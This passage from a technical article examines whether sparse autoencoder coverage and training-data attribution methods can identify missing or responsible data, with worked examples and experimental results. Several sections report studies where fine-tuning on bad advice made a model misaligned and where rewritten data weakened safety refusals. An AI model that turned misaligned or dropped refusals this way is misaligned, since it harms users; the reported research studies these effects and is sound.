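A more serious objection is that the method can find only concepts that the model already represents. If a model has never seen a language, it probably has no feature for that language, so the list of missing features won't include one. The Qwen Team accepts this limit and intends the method for concepts that a model learned in its initial training on large amounts of text but doesn't yet act on reliably. The limit matters little for that purpose, but it means that coverage can't be used to find what the initial training data lacked.

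The autoencoder can also miss concepts that the model represents. Korznikov and colleagues tested this on artificial activations built from 3,200 known features, some common but most rare. The best of four types of autoencoder recovered 43% of the features and the other three recovered 7% to 9%, although all four accounted for about 71% of the variation in the activations. Almost all the recovered features were among the most frequent. This is a major problem for finding gaps, because the kinds of input that a dataset lacks are often rare elsewhere too.

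The list of features also changes from one autoencoder to the next. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) cites a finding that autoencoders trained on the same data from different random starting points share only about 30% of their features. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared autoencoders trained on less data with one trained on 500 million tokens (words or parts of words). In one setup, only 2% of the features closely matched after 5 million tokens and 29% after 50 million, although the autoencoders trained on less data rebuilt the activations nearly as well. Two developers could therefore examine the same dataset and get quite different lists of missing features.

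The lists may still be useful for generating data. When Li and colleagues randomly changed 20% of the relevance labels, the overlap between the old and new lists of missing features fell to 67%, but the toxicity score fell only from 62.6% to 59.7%. The method is robust to such errors, but if a substantially different list works almost as well, the improvement is poor evidence that the original list identified the gaps responsible for the model's errors.

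Features from one model can partly make up for what another lacks. Qwen2-7B improved by 1.6 to 5.1 points more when Li and colleagues used missing features from Llama than when they used its own. Llama's features may have included concepts that Qwen2's did not, or they may have been easier for the generator to turn into good examples.

### Present but too rare

Coverage counts a feature as present after a single example. The 500 night photographs in the camera dataset would activate a feature for night, so coverage would report no gap even if 500 were far too few. The measure detects kinds of example that are absent but not those that are rare, and underrepresented kinds are often just rare.

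In the toxicity experiments, many of the relevant features may have been present in the full human-written dataset, HH-RLHF, but too rare to have much effect. The anchor corpus was a 10% sample of that dataset, so the full dataset should activate nearly all of the anchor corpus's features. But the detector trained on the full dataset scored 13 points lower than the one trained with FAC Synthesis.

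When Li and colleagues weighted each feature by how often it was active, the score fell only slightly, from 62.6% to 61.7%. Weighting by strength gave 63.0%. They conclude that which features the data cover matters more than how often or how strongly they are active. But their synthetic datasets had about one example per missing feature, so frequency varied too little for the weighting to have much effect. In a separate test, detectors improved as the number of examples per feature rose from one to five, with smaller gains each time.

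Methods for choosing training examples from large existing datasets have moved from checking whether features are present to measuring how strongly they activate. Yang, Nie and colleagues (2025), in *Diversity-driven Data Selection for Language Model Tuning through Sparse Autoencoder*, selected examples for the variety of their features. Swift and Psounis (2026), in *Follow the Features*, object that this treats weak and strong activations alike. They rank features by how strongly and consistently the whole dataset activates them, then choose the examples that best express the top features. With 100 examples, their method beat two other methods in one setting and lost to both in the other. Its top features included possessive endings and numbers after quotation marks. Because the ranking favours common features, it is also of little use for finding missing ones.

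Cui, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *H-MSAE*, give each feature credit that grows more slowly as examples accumulate. If $t$ is the total activation of a feature in the chosen data, its credit is

$$\phi(t)=(t+\epsilon)^\gamma-\epsilon^\gamma,\qquad 0<\gamma<1.$$

With $\gamma=0.5$ and a negligible $\epsilon$, the first unit of activation adds 1 and the fourth adds only 0.27. After the first example of a rare feature, further examples therefore still add a substantial amount, whereas under a yes-or-no measure they would add nothing. Cui and colleagues used this measure to choose 50,000 examples from a pool of 939,000. An 8-billion-parameter model trained on them averaged 61.6 across nine benchmarks, compared with 57.3 for a random 50,000 and 56.5 for the full pool. Their method also favours high-quality examples and controls their length. Without these two adjustments, a smaller model's average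 fell from 46.8 to 45.1, so coverage was not the only source of the gain.

Graded credit doesn't help find missing combinations of features. It would not reveal the lack of foxes at night away from the fence post, for example, because foxes, night scenes and posts are each common in the data. A coverage measure could count pairs of features, but 65,536 features form more than two billion pairs, and any dataset will lack most of them. A developer would need some other reason to look for a particular pair, such as a slice of data on which the model already fails.

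## The case against reading causes from internal signals

Slices, saliency maps, attribution scores and feature coverage all describe the current model, but the effect of adding night photographs would appear only in a future model trained on them. There are several reasons to think these signals couldn't determine that effect even if every method worked as intended.

### One failure, several possible causes

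Suppose again that the fox-and-dog classifier is right on 60% of night photographs. For each possible cause, the table shows how that accuracy should change if the developer makes one change to the data and retrains. It assumes that only one cause is at work, that the test labels are correct, and that new photographs come from the same cameras and annotators as the old ones.

| Cause | Add 2,000 night photographs | Correct the night labels | Make the fence post equally common beside foxes and dogs | Add 2,000 daytime photographs |
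|---|---|---|---|---|
| Too few examples | Large rise | No change | No change | Little change |
| Wrong labels | Little change | Large rise | No change | Little change |
| Shortcut | Small rise | No change | Large rise | Little change |
| Harder task | Little change | No change | No change | Little change |

More night photographs barely help if the labels are wrong, because the new labels repeat the annotators' mistake. Moving the post helps at night because the classifier then has to learn what the animals look like instead of relying on the post.

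Before the developer changes anything, the internal signals may look the same in every row. Slice discovery would return a cluster of night photographs with a high loss. The night photographs in the training set could have large gradients because they are rare, mislabelled or ambiguous, so they could get high attribution scores in three of the four rows. Saliency maps of daytime foxes might reveal the shortcut, but they wouldn't distinguish the other causes from one another.

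A wrong guess can have large consequences. Suppose the error rate on night photographs follows the learning curve from Chen and colleagues, with an exponent of 0.5. If the error rate would level off at 10% however many photographs the developer added, 2,000 more would raise accuracy from 60% to about 77%. If it would level off at 35%, the same 2,000 would raise accuracy to only about 63%.

The developer can't simply measure the parts of the error either. *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction* (2023) points out that researchers often can't estimate noise and bias directly, because both depend on the best possible classifier, which is usually unknown. Retraining on resampled data gives an estimate of the variance, but high variance doesn't prove that the group is too small. Chen and colleagues note that it can also arise because a group's inputs are more varied. Noisy features, such as blurry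 photographs, are another possible cause of gaps between groups. For linear regression, Khani and Liang found that neither more data nor a separate model for each group removes the gaps these features cause.

*Detecting Explanatory Insufficiency in Learned Representations* (2026) works through a similar thought experiment, in which a classifier is 95% accurate overall but keeps failing on one small group, even after retraining with different seeds. The possible explanations are noisier labels, conditions that the training data don't cover, a missing variable, and a representation that merges inputs that must be kept apart for the task. The proposed tests are to verify the labels independently, measure the missing variable, and try a richer representation on the same held-out group. Each test uses information that the original model and dataset don't contain.

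In principle, even a complete record of a model's weights might not be enough to identify the dataset it was trained on. *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (2021) formalises cases in which different datasets lead to nearly the same weights.

Signals can still count as evidence, because some are more likely under one cause than another. If maps of daytime fox images highlight the post, the model is more likely to be using the post as a shortcut. But wrong labels or too few examples could also be contributing to the failure, and the developer would have to change the data to find out.

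### Attribution when the responsible data is missing

Attribution has a further problem if the cause is an absence, because a missing photograph has no score. A very small model shows what influence functions return instead. Suppose a logistic regression computes a fox score

$$s = w_1 f + w_2 n,$$

where $f$ is 1 for a fox-like shape and −1 for a dog-like one, and $n$ is 1 at night and 0 in the daytime. All the training photographs are daytime ones. Training sets $w_1$ to 2, but $w_2$ keeps its random starting value, which we can take to be −3 to make the effect obvious. A fox at night then gets a score of $2-3=-1$, or a 27% probability of being a fox. If $w_2$ were 0, the probability would be 88%, so the error comes entirely from $w_2$.

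For a training photograph with label $y$ and predicted probability $p$, the gradient with respect to $w_2$ is $(p-y)n$, which is zero for every photograph in the training set because $n$ is always zero there. So no training photograph can have influence through $w_2$, the weight that caused the error. The photographs still have influence through $w_1$, so the developer gets a full ranking with daytime photographs at the top and no sign that anything is missing.

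The same formula can score a made-up photograph. A photograph of a fox at night would have a gradient of $0.27-1=-0.73$ on $w_2$. But the developer would first have to think of night photographs. The size of the score would also mean little, because the training loss has no curvature in the direction of $w_2$ and the damping term $\lambda$ alone sets the scale. Making $\lambda$ ten times smaller makes the $w_2$ part of the score ten times larger. *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution* (2026) focuses on uncertainty from missing training data, but its method also ranks only the examples that are present.

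Li and colleagues describe influence in terms of what would happen if a training example were changed in a specified way, and a developer can't specify a change to an example that is absent. Koh and Liang's hospital experiment avoided this problem because four of the 24 children remained in the training data. If Koh and Liang had deleted all 24, no patient would have had any influence through the weight for children.

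A training set can contain night photographs even if none appear in a list of its influential examples. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (Dai, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) ranked the sentences that supported small language models' grasp of 15 grammatical phenomena. At most 34% of the 60,000 most influential sentences contained the phenomenon itself, and for 14 of the 15 phenomena the share was below 19%. The other sentences were indirect evidence, and many shared part of the relevant grammatical structure.

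Retraining without 60,000 sentences that provided indirect evidence lowered accuracy by a median of 12 points more than retraining without random sentences of similar length and word frequency. A model can therefore learn to handle one kind of input from examples of another, so a gap in the data doesn't always cause a failure. *Rewriting History* (2025) similarly found that adding documents relevant to a fact doesn't guarantee that a language model learns it, and that removing them doesn't always stop the model from learning it.

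Supporters of attribution can reply that harmful examples from other groups sometimes reveal the gap. *Data Debiasing with Datamodels (D3M)* (2024) gives the example of a classifier that predicts age from photographs of faces and whose training set has too many old men and young women. The classifier may use gender to predict age and then fail on old women. Attribution should rank many of the old men and young women as harmful to those predictions, because the classifier learned the shortcut from them. A developer who notices this can infer that old women and young men are scarce in the training set.

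This inference works if the existing data taught the model a wrong rule and the developer can recognise what the harmful examples have in common. It fails in the small model above, where no photograph pushed $w_2$ in the wrong direction. It can also fail because the common property is hard to identify. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) used influence scores to identify training examples that made language models more or less misaligned, but found no convincing explanation for why those examples were influential. The scores correlated somewhat with how wrong and how assertive the advice was, but selecting data by those two properties worked less well than selecting it by influence.

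Even a recognisable pattern may be a poor guide to the size of the effect. *From Behavior to Provenance* (2026) tested attribution on models for tabular data with known synthetic sources. For a shortcut, data from the matching source was 1.81 times as common in TracIn's top 5% as expected by chance, compared with 1.60 times for influence functions. But removing the data that influence functions selected had the larger effect. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (2026) also notes that the examples that most influenced a model need not be the best ones to add next.

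### Retraining is random

Two training runs on the same photographs can produce different models, so removing a photograph doesn't have one fixed effect. *f-INE* (2025) found that three methods for estimating that effect, influence functions, TRAK and TracIn, all gave inconsistent results when only the order of the training data changed.

This makes individual errors harder to explain. Suppose the classifier misclassifies a particular night fox in half of all training runs on the same data. The data can explain why the error happens half the time, but this particular model made it by chance.

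Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, propose predicting how the whole distribution of outcomes would change. Let $P_D$ be the distribution of a model's output over many training runs on dataset $D$, and $P_{D\setminus z}$ the distribution without example $z$. They define the influence of $z$ as

$$\mathrm{DistInf}(z)=\Delta\big(P_D,\,P_{D\setminus z}\big),$$

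where $\Delta$ is a chosen measure of difference. It can compare the means or the variances. It can also be the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other.

A developer can estimate this without retraining for every example by first training several models on the full dataset with different seeds. The developer then uses unrolling or influence functions to predict how each model's output would shift if it had been trained without $z$, and compares the original outputs with the shifted ones.

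The choice of $\Delta$ can change which data looks important. In a small regression task, removing one example changed the average prediction most, while removing another changed it only modestly but made the predictions much more uncertain. For a network trained on handwritten digits, Mlodozeniec and colleagues ranked random subsets of the training data by their effects on retraining. The top 10% by change in mean shared 54% of its subsets with the top 10% by Wasserstein distance, but only 11% with the top 10% by change in variance.

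Small effects take a lot of computation to confirm. Suppose accuracy on night photographs has a standard deviation of 4 points between training runs, and removing one photograph lowers the average by 0.5 points. For the difference to equal two standard errors, the developer would need 512 runs with the photograph and 512 without it. If adding 2,000 photographs raised accuracy by 10 points, two runs with them and two without would be enough.

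Mlodozeniec and colleagues found a similar pattern in a model that predicts the strength of concrete. They removed each of four training examples in turn and retrained with 500 seeds each time. The correlation between predicted and actual outputs was close to zero for individual runs but approached 90% for averages over hundreds of seeds. Four examples are too few for a precise estimate, but the result suggests that random variation hides real effects of single examples.

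They also used influence functions to choose 5,000 images to remove from CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 small training images. They trained ten classifiers with different seeds. Removing one set of images chosen from the average scores improved accuracy more than removing a separate set for each classifier, chosen from its own scores. If the scores described each run accurately, the separate sets should have done at least as well. Influence functions seem better at predicting the average over many runs than at explaining one model, and a developer planning the next dataset needs the average.

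### Attribution decay

Even a perfect estimate of the average effect may be close to zero for every training example. Zheng Dai and David Gifford reported evidence of this in *Nature Communications* in August 2026. MIT's *When AI art has no author* (2026) describes their experiments on diffusion models, which generate images by gradually removing noise. They found that each example matters less to any particular output as the training set grows, and they call this attribution decay.

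Testing this directly would require training a new model for every removed image. Dai and Gifford instead built diffusion ensembles, each made of many smaller components trained on different subsets of the data. To remove an image, they switch off every component trained on it. The remaining components were trained without that image, so the method needs no retraining and no estimate of the image's influence.

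Dai and Gifford compared their ensembles with 24 conventional diffusion models trained on the same data, because the result would have been less interesting if the ensembles were weak generators. The images were about equally good by standard measures. The ensembles did very poorly with little data but improved faster than the conventional models as the data grew.

For each generated image $x$, they produced the versions $x_{-k}$ that the ensemble would have generated without each piece of training data $k$. The counterfactual radius is the distance to the most different version:

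$$R(x)=\max_k d(x,x_{-k}).$$

Across 24 ensembles trained on between 256 and more than 160,000 images, the radius shrank as an inverse power of dataset size, whether $d$ compared pixels or meaning. With large datasets, removing any one image, or every image by one artist, often left the output essentially unchanged. *‘Attribution decay’ complicates the picture of AI-generated images, scientists find* (Yavuz, 2026) shows an image from a model trained on the work of 744 artists, next to the versions the model would have generated without each artist's work.

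A weakness of this removal method, as Murata, Takida and colleagues (2026) point out in *What If This Source Had Never Been Used?*, is that switching off components leaves a smaller ensemble than training a new one without the source would. But Dai and Gifford also trained 1,282 separate models at a small scale and found the same decay. It persisted when they removed a fixed fraction of the data, so it doesn't happen only because one image makes up a smaller share of a larger dataset.

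Dai argues that if removing a piece of data leaves the output unchanged, it makes little sense to attribute the output to that piece. This is reasonable for single images, but the data as a whole may still have had an effect. The classifier learned its shortcut from the fence-post photographs as a group, even though no single one was necessary. Dai also says in Yavuz's article that a model trained without any of David Hockney's paintings might still produce something similar, because parodies and other traces of his work would remain. Attribution decay is therefore a stronger objection to tracing an error to individual photographs or sources than to claiming that a whole kind of photograph is missing.

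Sources can also keep their influence if nothing else in the data replaces them. Murata and colleagues built image generators from a fixed base model and a separate component for each source, such as an invented character. A rule fixed in advance sets how much each component contributes for a given prompt. Removing a source mainly changed the images that had relied on it. But their design keeps the sources apart, so a model trained on all of them together might behave differently.

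Some evidence suggests that single examples also lose value in classifiers. Covert, Ji and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for the Value of Individual Data Points in Machine Learning*, measured how much adding an example $z$ to a dataset of $k$ examples lowers the average test loss. For three kinds of small classifier, the average contribution closely followed

$$\psi_k(z)\approx\frac{c(z)}{k^{\alpha(z)}},$$

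with $\alpha$ often between 1 and 1.5. If the dataset becomes ten times larger, the contribution falls to a tenth of its former size when $\alpha=1$ and to about a thirtieth when $\alpha=1.5$. Because $\alpha$ differs between examples, the most valuable example in a small dataset may not be the most valuable in a large one. These figures describe average loss, whereas Dai and Gifford measured the largest change to a single output. A classifier's answer can also flip after a tiny change in its score, although a different random seed might flip it too.

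Whether attribution decay occurs in large language models is still an open question, according to MIT. In small language models, large sets of related examples can matter. In the grammar experiments by Dai and colleagues, removing 60,000 sentences, only about 2.5% of the training data, lowered accuracy a lot.

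## Do high attribution scores identify the data responsible?

An attribution score predicts what would happen if the training data changed, so researchers can test it by changing the data. They remove or alter the high-scoring examples, retrain the model, and compare the effect with that of an equally large random change. The predictions hold up well in small, simple models. Results in language models are mixed and depend heavily on what the researchers changed and what they compared it with.

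### Group effects in simple models

Koh, Ang and colleagues tested influence functions on whole groups of examples in *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects* (2019). They trained logistic regressions on five datasets, including the hospital records that Koh and Liang had used. For each dataset they built 1,700 groups, each with between 0.25% and 25% of the training examples. Many groups consisted of similar examples, or of examples with a high influence on the same test input. They chose such groups to make the test hard, because removing one changes a model more than removing a random group.

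The predicted effects were usually too small, sometimes by a lot, but they put the groups in nearly the right order, with a rank correlation between predicted and actual effects of 0.89 to 0.99. In the example with the numbers 1, 2, 3 and 10, the ranking was also correct and the size wrong. When Koh and colleagues recalculated the curvature without the removed group, the estimates came close to the actual effects.

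They also constructed cases in which the predicted and actual effects correlate poorly, so the high correlations depend on the real datasets and aren't guaranteed in general. Logistic regression also satisfies the assumptions that neural networks break, such as a single optimum with positive curvature around it.

Two of their applications bear on underrepresentation, and they show that the relation between a group's size and its estimated influence varies by dataset. In a dataset of sentence pairs written by crowdworkers, a worker's estimated influence did not correlate with the number of examples the worker had contributed. In a medical dataset labelled by automatic rules, a rule's estimated influence correlated with the number of examples it had labelled, but not with its accuracy.

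### Removing a property and looking for it with influence

Researchers rarely know which training documents taught a language model what. Sindlinger and colleagues got around this by removing a property from the data before they tested attribution. One property was the reflexive pronoun, as in "the boy hurt himself". They used a parser to find sentences containing one, then trained one model on all the text and another on the text without those sentences.

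Each test item pairs a correct sentence with an incorrect one, such as "the boy hurt herself", and a model passes if it gives the correct sentence the higher probability. Sindlinger and colleagues kept only the pairs that the full model passed and the filtered model failed. The removed sentences appear to have been necessary for passing these pairs, so a good attribution method should rank those sentences near the top.

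They ranked each training sentence $z$ by the difference between its influence on the correct sentence $s^+$ and its influence on the incorrect one $s^-$:

$$\Delta I(z) = I(z,s^+) - I(z,s^-).$$

The subtraction should cancel the influence of whatever the two sentences share, such as boys and injuries, and leave the influence related to the pronoun. The attribution methods tested were K-FAC, TrackStar and plain gradient similarity. The models used the GPT-2 architecture and trained on 68 million to 5.6 billion tokens.

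The table gives the share of the ten highest-ranked sentences that had the removed property, for the best influence method on the largest models. BM25 is a keyword search that scores a text by the words it shares with the query, giving rare words more weight.

| Property removed | Example | Best influence method | BM25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "There" with a quantifier | "There are few cars" | up to 86% | Lower |
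| Word order in questions | "Which girls ran?" | up to 51% | About the same |
| Words that need a negative | "I'm not playing anymore" | up to 51% | Lower |
| Reflexive pronouns | "The boy hurt himself" | 30% | 100% |
| Facts, mixed public-domain text | "Paris is in France" | 35% | Lower |
| Facts, Wikipedia | "Paris is in France" | 26% | Lower |

K-FAC did best on all four grammatical properties and TrackStar did best on facts, while gradient similarity was consistently the weakest. Sentences with the property scored higher on average than the rest in most combinations of property, method and amount of training data, so the scores carry information about the responsible data. But a developer usually reads the top of a list, and for reflexives and facts most of the top ten sentences lacked the property.

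The ranking also depends on having the incorrect sentence. Using influence on the correct sentence alone gave fairly similar rankings for "there", questions and facts, but not for reflexives or words that need a negative. This is less of a problem for a developer with a misclassified photograph, who has both the wrong answer and the right one.

### Why the results on facts are hard to interpret

For facts, Sindlinger and colleagues removed the sentences that mention both halves of a fact, such as "Paris" and "France". They also removed sentences that mention only one half, unless that name was very common. A model counted as knowing a fact only if it ranked the right answer first under three different phrasings.

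Removing all this text lowered accuracy surprisingly little. On the mixed text, accuracy on 601 facts fell from 18.8% to 15.1%. The full model answered about 113 of the facts correctly, and the filtered model got 52 of those wrong but still answered more than half correctly. The filter probably missed some sentences because names take many forms, but some correct answers may not have depended on any sentence that stated the fact.

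The filtered model lost 52 facts, but a fall of 3.7 points is a net loss of only about 22, so about 30 other facts must have gone from wrong to right. Sindlinger and colleagues attribute these gains to interference between facts. For instance, a model that wrongly named Warsaw as the capital of the Czech Republic can switch to Prague when sentences about Warsaw are removed. If 30 answers can improve after the removal of text that was supposed to support them, some of the 52 losses probably had other causes too. For those facts, even a perfect attribution method should not be expected to rank the removed sentences highly.

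A control model trained without an equally large random set of sentences would show how many answers change anyway, as would repeating the training with other random seeds. Sindlinger and colleagues used one seed per condition, which they list as a limitation.

On the other hand, the precision of 35% may be too high, because the relevant sentences were ranked against far fewer others than the full corpus contains. Scoring the whole corpus would have taken too much compute, so for each fact the researchers scored all the sentences that state it and a fixed sample of 5 million others.

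### The other sentences at the top of the list

Most of the high-scoring sentences without the property were still related to it. For "the boy hurt himself", K-FAC might return something like "the boy hurt his knee", where a pronoun also has to agree with "boy". For "I'm not playing anymore", it returned sentences with a negative but no word like "anymore", and sentences with such a word but no negative.

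Sindlinger and colleagues judged the relevance of these sentences by their form and didn't retrain the model without them. The grammar experiments by Dai and colleagues partly fill this gap, because removing such indirect evidence lowered accuracy. Some of the sentences counted as mistakes in the table may therefore have contributed to the model's answers, in which case precision understates how well influence works.

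The results for facts are less reassuring. With K-FAC on the Wikipedia model, 66% of the top ten sentences mentioned only one half of the fact, and 19% mentioned both. Between 4% and 9% stated the right kind of relation but with a different answer, such as the capital of Germany for a question about France. About 22% were fragments without a full verb, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." Sindlinger and colleagues trace the fragments to a step that scales every sentence's gradient to the same length, which gives a single name in a very short text a lot of weight.

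A model may really learn that "Paris" is a likely answer from thousands of sentences that only mention Paris. But the high scores of such sentences are at least partly a product of the scoring method, and in a list, the sentences the model learned from look much the same as those that score highly because of the method. If a model gets a fact wrong, a developer can't tell from the list whether the training text lacked statements of the fact or the method missed them.

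### Keyword search as a rival

BM25 doesn't use the model at all, so an attribution method that can't beat it is hard to justify. It found reflexives perfectly because the pairs differ in a word like "himself", and any sentence with that word matches. It did worse than influence on facts, mainly because the score for the incorrect sentence was subtracted from the score for the correct one. "Paris is in France" and "Paris is in Germany" differ only in the country, so after the subtraction BM25 matched any mention of France. It did much better when Sindlinger and colleagues ranked by the correct sentence alone.

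Earlier studies also found that BM25 was better than gradient methods at retrieving texts that state a fact. In one of these studies, which used models with 7 and 35 billion parameters, the supporting documents were among the 500 most influential in only 30% to 55% of cases.

*Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* suggests that gradients can miss text that plainly states the answer when many documents teach the same fact. The researchers fine-tuned a language model with 4 billion parameters on invented facts that it could not have learned elsewhere in its training, such as the value that a made-up function always returns. As the number of documents teaching each fact rose from 1 to 50, the share of them that TRAK recovered fell from about 90% to below 10%, and EK-FAC's share fell from 70% to 45%. Irrelevant documents that imitated the wording of the test questions reduced TRAK's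 share to almost zero. BM25 did well throughout, because each function had a unique name.

The researchers traced much of the problem to the loss. If the model gives the correct next word a probability $p$, the gradient of the usual loss $-\log p$ is

$$\nabla(-\log p) = (1-p)\,\nabla\!\left(-\log\frac{p}{1-p}\right).$$

Documents that taught the model a fact can score poorly because the model learned the fact well. Once it has, $p$ is close to 1 at the word that states the fact, and the factor $1-p$ nearly removes that word from the score. The factor is 0.01 at $p=0.99$, compared with 0.5 for an unrelated, harder-to-predict word at $p=0.5$. When the score is averaged over the document, dozens of unrelated words outweigh the one that states the fact.

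In one setting with 50 documents per fact, dropping the factor and averaging only the ten highest-scoring words raised the share of those documents that plain gradient similarity recovered from 1% to 100%. The changes also helped in a retraining test on real facts, in which the researchers removed the highest-ranked documents and measured how far accuracy fell, averaged over eight seeds. Dropping the factor increased the fall from 8% to 40% for TRAK, and making both changes increased it from 30% to 46% for EK-FAC. Some of the poor results for influence functions may therefore come from correctable faults in a particular score. Sindlinger and colleagues used the standard loss, and nobody knows how their table would look with the corrected one.

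Keyword search is also limited as a way of finding causes, because it finds text that mentions a subject whether or not that text affected the model, and it misses text that affected the model without containing the search terms. Dai and colleagues found that similarity in wording, measured with BM25, didn't explain why their indirect evidence was influential. For a developer who only wants to know whether the training data contains statements of a fact, BM25 is the better tool. Searching the camera photographs by time of day would likewise show what the data contains.

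### Scores averaged over parts of a corpus

Scores for single documents are noisy, but averaging over many documents should cancel some of the noise. Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Capability Provenance in Language Models*, did this for OLMo3-7B, a language model whose training data is public. They sorted 5.7 million documents into 576 bins, one for each combination of 24 topics and 24 formats, and averaged each bin's influence on four benchmarks.

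Among the bins, technical documentation had the highest influence on three benchmarks of science and school knowledge. For SocialIQA, which tests reasoning about everyday social situations, the most influential bins were literature, social life and customer support. Matlin and colleagues suggest that social reasoning depends more on literary and narrative text.

They tested the scores with machine unlearning, which trains an existing model further to make it worse on chosen documents. Each step follows

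$$g=\frac{g_{retain}}{\lVert g_{retain}\rVert}-\frac{g_{forget}}{\lVert g_{forget}\rVert},$$

where $g_{forget}$ is the gradient of the loss on the documents to forget and $g_{retain}$ the gradient on a broad sample of other text. Moving against $g$ raises the first loss and lowers the second. In each topic, they compared forgetting the 200 most influential documents with forgetting 200 random documents from the same topic. This is a demanding control, because an influence score that only identified the right topic would do no better than chance.

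The table gives the median extra loss of accuracy from forgetting the influential documents, over 24 topics and three seeds.

| Benchmark | Accuracy before (%) | Extra loss (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| SocialIQA | 80.3 | 1.60 | 1.30 to 2.20 |
| MMLU STEM | 59.7 | 0.20 | −0.03 to 0.55 |
| MMLU Social Sciences | 75.2 | 0.17 | −0.18 to 0.42 |
| ARC-Challenge (science questions) | 83.4 | −0.26 | −0.43 to −0.09 |

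The scores clearly picked out documents that mattered for SocialIQA. For the other three benchmarks, forgetting the documents scored as influential did about as much damage as forgetting random ones, and on ARC-Challenge it did slightly less. The map of influential bins looked just as orderly for these benchmarks as for SocialIQA, so an orderly map was not evidence that the scores were right.

The topics also did poorly in a further check. When Matlin and colleagues made the model unlearn 2,000 documents from a single topic, its accuracy typically fell no more than when it unlearned documents drawn at random from the whole corpus. Unlearning is an imperfect substitute for retraining, though. It damages a finished model instead of producing the one that would have existed without the documents, so it could both miss real effects and create false ones.

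*MathaMAGICal* (2026) also found that broad patterns were more reliable than individual scores. It used MAGIC to study the period when a model acquires a capability. Over a short stretch of training, the scores predicted the effect of removing data and retraining. Over the full run, the calculation failed numerically, and a version that limited extreme values didn't predict the effect of removing data. Rankings from one run didn't carry over to another, but some patterns across families of examples did.

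### Bad advice and plausible stories

*The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* has some of the best evidence that influence can identify consequential data. The researchers fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B on 5,900 examples of bad career advice, and the model then gave misaligned answers to 45% of a set of mostly unrelated questions. They scored the training examples, removed a fifth of them and retrained the model 12 times for each condition.

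| Fifth of the data removed | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| None | 45% |
| Random | About 45% |
| Highest influence | About 40% |
| Lowest influence | Almost 55% |

WildGuard, a classifier trained to recognise harmful text, was a much worse guide. Removing the examples it rated most harmful made no significant difference. The influence scores were also informative in the middle of the ranking. When the researchers trained models on separate tenths of the ranked data, misalignment generally rose with the score, from 20 points below that of a model trained on a random tenth to 20 points above it.

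To look for a readable explanation, the researchers had a language model rate every example for how wrong and how confident the advice was, how much harm it could do, how vulnerable the user seemed and how subtle the problem was. A developer reading the top of the influence list would probably notice that it leaned towards wrong, assertive advice. People expect explanations like "confident, obviously wrong advice makes the model misaligned".

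But choosing training data by these ratings changed the misalignment rate less than choosing it by influence did. Wrongness and confidence may be only part of what matters, or they may tend to occur alongside something else that does. In the fence post example, this would be like noticing that the influential fox photographs are all brightly lit and removing bright photographs, when the post happens to stand in a sunny spot.

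Comparing models makes it less likely that the text alone explains the rankings. On two of the three kinds of bad advice, the rankings from some pairs of models were negatively correlated. Rankings from two runs of the same model correlated at 0.75 to 0.85, so noise can't explain all of the difference between models. A piece of advice is just as wrong and just as confident whichever model trains on it, so these properties can't explain why it influences one model more than another.

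A developer can therefore have good influence scores but a bad explanation of them, and needs evidence for the explanation before acting on it. For example, if the developer looks through a list of influential photographs and concludes that the model fails because night photographs are rare, that conclusion would need its own test even if every score on the list were exact.

### Deleting examples and rewriting them

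The effects in the bad-advice experiments were moderate, and they came from removing a fifth of a dataset in which every example was harmful. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* looked for effects on abstention, which means declining to answer a question that has no reliable answer. It used ordinary fine-tuning data, where only some examples are relevant to abstention. The researchers scored the data for four language models with 1 to 7 billion parameters and changed the 2.5% of examples scored as most helpful or most harmful to abstention.

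They first changed only the weight of the selected examples, minimising

$$\sum_i w_i\,\ell_i(\theta),\qquad w_i=\begin{cases}\alpha & \text{if example } i \text{ is selected}\\ 1 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Setting $\alpha=0$ deletes the examples and $\alpha=2$ doubles their weight. Influence functions are meant to predict the effects of this kind of change, but on a much smaller scale. The effects were small and inconsistent, were not reliably better than those for random examples, and sometimes went in the wrong direction. Other values of $\alpha$ didn't produce a steady trend either.

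The researchers then kept the selected questions but rewrote the answers. Rewriting the answers as abstentions made the models abstain more, and rewriting them to encourage an answer made the models abstain less. Both effects were larger and lasted longer than those from rewriting random examples.

Repeating the experiment with safety refusals on the 7-billion-parameter model produced a similar pattern. The table gives the model's score on WJB-Harmful, a benchmark of harmful requests where a higher score is safer. The model trained on the original data scored 79.2.

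| Change | Most "helpful" examples | Most "harmful" examples | Random examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete | 78.4 | 78.4 | 76.3 |
| Double the weight | 77.9 | 78.4 | 79.3 |
| Rewrite towards refusal | 88.0 | 83.1 | 79.5 |
| Rewrite against refusal | 33.4 | 47.1 | 34.6 |

Deleting the supposedly helpful examples gave the same benchmark score as deleting the supposedly harmful ones. If the attribution scores had predicted the effects of deletion, one benchmark score would have fallen and the other risen. Rewriting towards refusal worked better on influential examples than on random ones, but it also made the model refuse many more harmless requests. Rewriting against refusal had such a strong effect that random examples worked as well as influential ones on this benchmark, but on HarmBench the "helpful" examples worked clearly better, with a score of 41.6 against 63.1 for random ones.

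The success of rewriting supports the claim that influence can find questions where a different answer would change the model's behaviour. It doesn't prove that influence found the responsible examples, because a rewritten example teaches the model something new, and its effect doesn't reveal what the original taught. The researchers themselves say that rewriting isn't a test of the influence estimate.

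A developer could still use influence scores to decide where new examples would help most, without claiming that the existing ones caused the failure. One of the "harmful" examples asks whether two pieces of music are alike or whether the model doesn't know them, and the answer compares them confidently. Deleting such an example wouldn't show the model how to abstain on that sort of question, but rewriting the answer to abstain would.

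Deletion may have had so little effect because many other examples taught the same behaviour. It worked better in the experiments by Kowal and colleagues and in the biosecurity experiment with MAGIC, where the researchers had deliberately included harmful data and the source was more concentrated. A developer with a problem spread across a large, mixed dataset should expect results closer to those of the abstention experiments.

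### What would settle the question

The experiments so far used different models, changed different amounts of data and had different controls, so it's hard to say which difference explains the conflicting results. A more decisive test would be to attribute one failure and then retrain after removing several sets of the same size from the same dataset.

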